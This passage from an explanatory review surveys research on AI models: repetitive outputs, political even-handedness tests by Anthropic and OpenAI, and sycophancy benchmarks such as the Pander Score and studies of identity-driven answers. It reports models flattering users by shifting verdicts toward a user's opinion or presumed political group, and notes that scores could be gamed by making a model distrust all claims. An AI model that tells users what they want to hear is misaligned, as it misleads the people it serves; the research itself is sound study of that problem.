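In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other even if one calls it a river and the other a thief. They found that when replies to the same request expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two or three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. In a new sample of 750 metaphors from 15 Google, Anthropic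 and OpenAI models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river.

People also often use river metaphors, but neither study collected metaphors from people, so we can't tell whether the models are more repetitive than a group of human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the replies more varied, which suggests that users can reduce the repetition without waiting for developers to train models differently.

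A model's replies can be repetitive without being one-sided. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that replies from tuned models look alike partly because each one combines points that an untuned model would spread across several replies. Ten nearly identical replies that each explain both sides of a dispute would be more useful than ten different verdicts. On a question such as how old the Earth is, every model should give the same answer.

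### Even-handedness

AI companies test whether their models treat political opponents alike. Anthropic has published such results for its models since February 2025, and in November 2025 it released its test for others to use. The test consists of pairs of prompts on the same political topic, one written from the left and one from the right. For instance, one user might ask for help arguing for stricter gun laws, and another for looser ones. A language model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, how well they engage with opposing views, and how often the tested model refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were judged even-handed on 94 or 95 percent of pairs, GPT-5 on 89 percent and Llama 4 on 66 percent.

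The choice of grader affects the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader may also have political leanings that don't show in its own replies. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models give balanced answers to questions on which people have no consensus, but take sides on such questions when they act as judges.

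OpenAI published its own test a month before Anthropic did, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test compares a model's replies with reference answers that follow OpenAI's Model Spec, and grades the replies for five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's viewpoint and amplifying the user's political tone. GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias on this test than OpenAI's earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

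Each company therefore chose the standard that its own models had to meet. OpenAI measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's rules, and Anthropic tests for a trait that it trains Claude to have. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic admits "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The scores are good evidence that a company met its aim, but they can't show that the aim was right. A paired test also can't detect a fault that affects both replies equally, such as a false statistic that appears in each.

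### When the answer follows the user

A test for sycophancy has to change the user's opinion without giving the model a good reason to change its answer. Many older tests only counted how often a model switched. *BASIL* (2025) explains that this is inadequate because the user's message may contain real evidence, in which case switching is rational.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, took more care over this. They chose 349 factual claims on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. For each claim, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 32 prompts between them, which ranged from sceptical to convinced and avoided offering new evidence. The same two models then screened out any prompt that seemed to contain some. They also estimated v, the probability that the prompt seems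 to give the claim, and c, the probability that the reply seems to give it. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted the line

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The baseline α allows some claims to be more plausible than others, and the slope β measures how far the reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100.

In August 2026, the leading models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai). If a model with a score of 28 gives a claim a 40 percent chance when the user seems to put it at 20 percent, it would give the same claim about a 59 percent chance when the user seems to put it at 80 percent. The model would tell the first user that the claim is probably false and the second that it is probably true, although neither has offered any evidence.

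All 18 models did worse when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted than when the user discussed the claim. When Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered to the user, the leading models scored between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. So a model that would correct a false belief in conversation may still write a leaflet that spreads it.

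The scores depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts by Gemini 3 Flash, though their ranking hardly changed. Claude Fable 5's score of about 0 therefore depends partly on the mix of prompts.

On political questions, a model's answer may depend on who the user is as well as what the user thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 models short news items based on 450 policy dilemmas and asked for an opinion. Each prompt included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, rated each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The table shows the gap between the replies to right-leaning and left-leaning users.

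| Model | Only the user's identity varies | Only the user's opinion varies |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi-K2.5's answers moved away from the user's stated opinion and strongly towards the opinion it predicted for the user's group. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning view, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. A test that varied only opinions would have missed this effect of identity. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (rank correlation −0.76).

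A user's political group is not evidence about whether a regulation works, so the model's verdict on that should not shift with it. But Fu and colleagues told the model that the analysis was for this particular user, so some of the shift may be a change of emphasis to suit her concerns. A single left-right score can't distinguish that from a change of conclusion. There is some evidence of a worse fault, which is that the share of replies treating one position as the only defensible one rose from 18 percent when the model was told nothing about the user to 30 percent when it was told her identity and 38 percent when it was told her opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* likewise reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals her own.

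Models seem to go along with users' false claims more because they give unsupported remarks too much weight as evidence than because they are trying to please. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a false claim to each question and varied who made it. The models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than they followed the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed the user.

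Shapira and colleagues call a change of answer warranted if the support available at the time justified it, whether or not the new answer is correct. This is the sensible standard, because a model can't look up the correct answer. The same standard applies to the person in charge at the flooded mine, who was right to block neither shaft given what she knew.

### What users make of the answers

Users' ratings are a poor guide to which answers serve them best. Shapira and colleagues cite research in which people gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed their views. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* which found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on the AI.

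*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that agreeable answers can mislead even a user who reasons well. Suppose a woman suspects that a restaurant is bad but considers it equally likely that she is wrong. She expects 80 percent of its reviews to be negative if she is right and 40 percent if she is wrong. Each negative review chosen at random should double her odds of being right, so after three she should be 8/9, or about 89 percent, sure. But if a chatbot picked three negative reviews because they fit her suspicion, it would have found them either way, and she should still be at 50 percent. If she assumes that the reviews were chosen at random, which is her only mistake, she becomes more confident without learning anything about the restaurant.

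This argument favours overviews over replies that support the user's view, but it doesn't show that people learn more from an overview than from a verdict or an openly declared position. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants whether they felt represented, not what they had learned or whom they trusted. Researchers could test this directly by randomly giving each person an overview, a verdict or a declared position, then later checking what they knew and how well they could explain the other side.

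### Gaining on one measure and losing on another

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models adopted a claim from the user and from a credible source, using both true and false claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21 percent of the time and the credible source's claim 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 percent and 98 percent. Instructions that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less willing to accept a credible source. A company that published only the rate for user claims could therefore improve its result by making its model less willing to accept claims from anyone.

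Models that cover more viewpoints can seem less neutral. On the political questions, o4-mini covered more viewpoints than any other model Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested, yet people in an earlier study had ranked it the second most slanted. Across the seven models in both studies, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but the pattern is plausible because a bland reply can seem neutral to everyone without representing anyone's views.

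Covering a range of views also competes with answering directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a similar coverage score for statements meant to unite factions of simulated lawmakers, and warns that longer texts could inflate the score. The formula does not reward a short reply or one that tells the user which view has the better arguments.

The conflict with accuracy is more serious. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided it by choosing questions about values. But suppose someone applied their score to the age of the Earth, and 70 percent of the participants accepted the geologists' figure while 30 percent were young-Earth creationists. A reply that gave only 4.54 billion years would cover one of the two viewpoints and score 0.5, while a reply that presented both ages as reasonable could satisfy both groups and score 1. Training a model to maximise coverage on every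 question would therefore train it to give the second reply.
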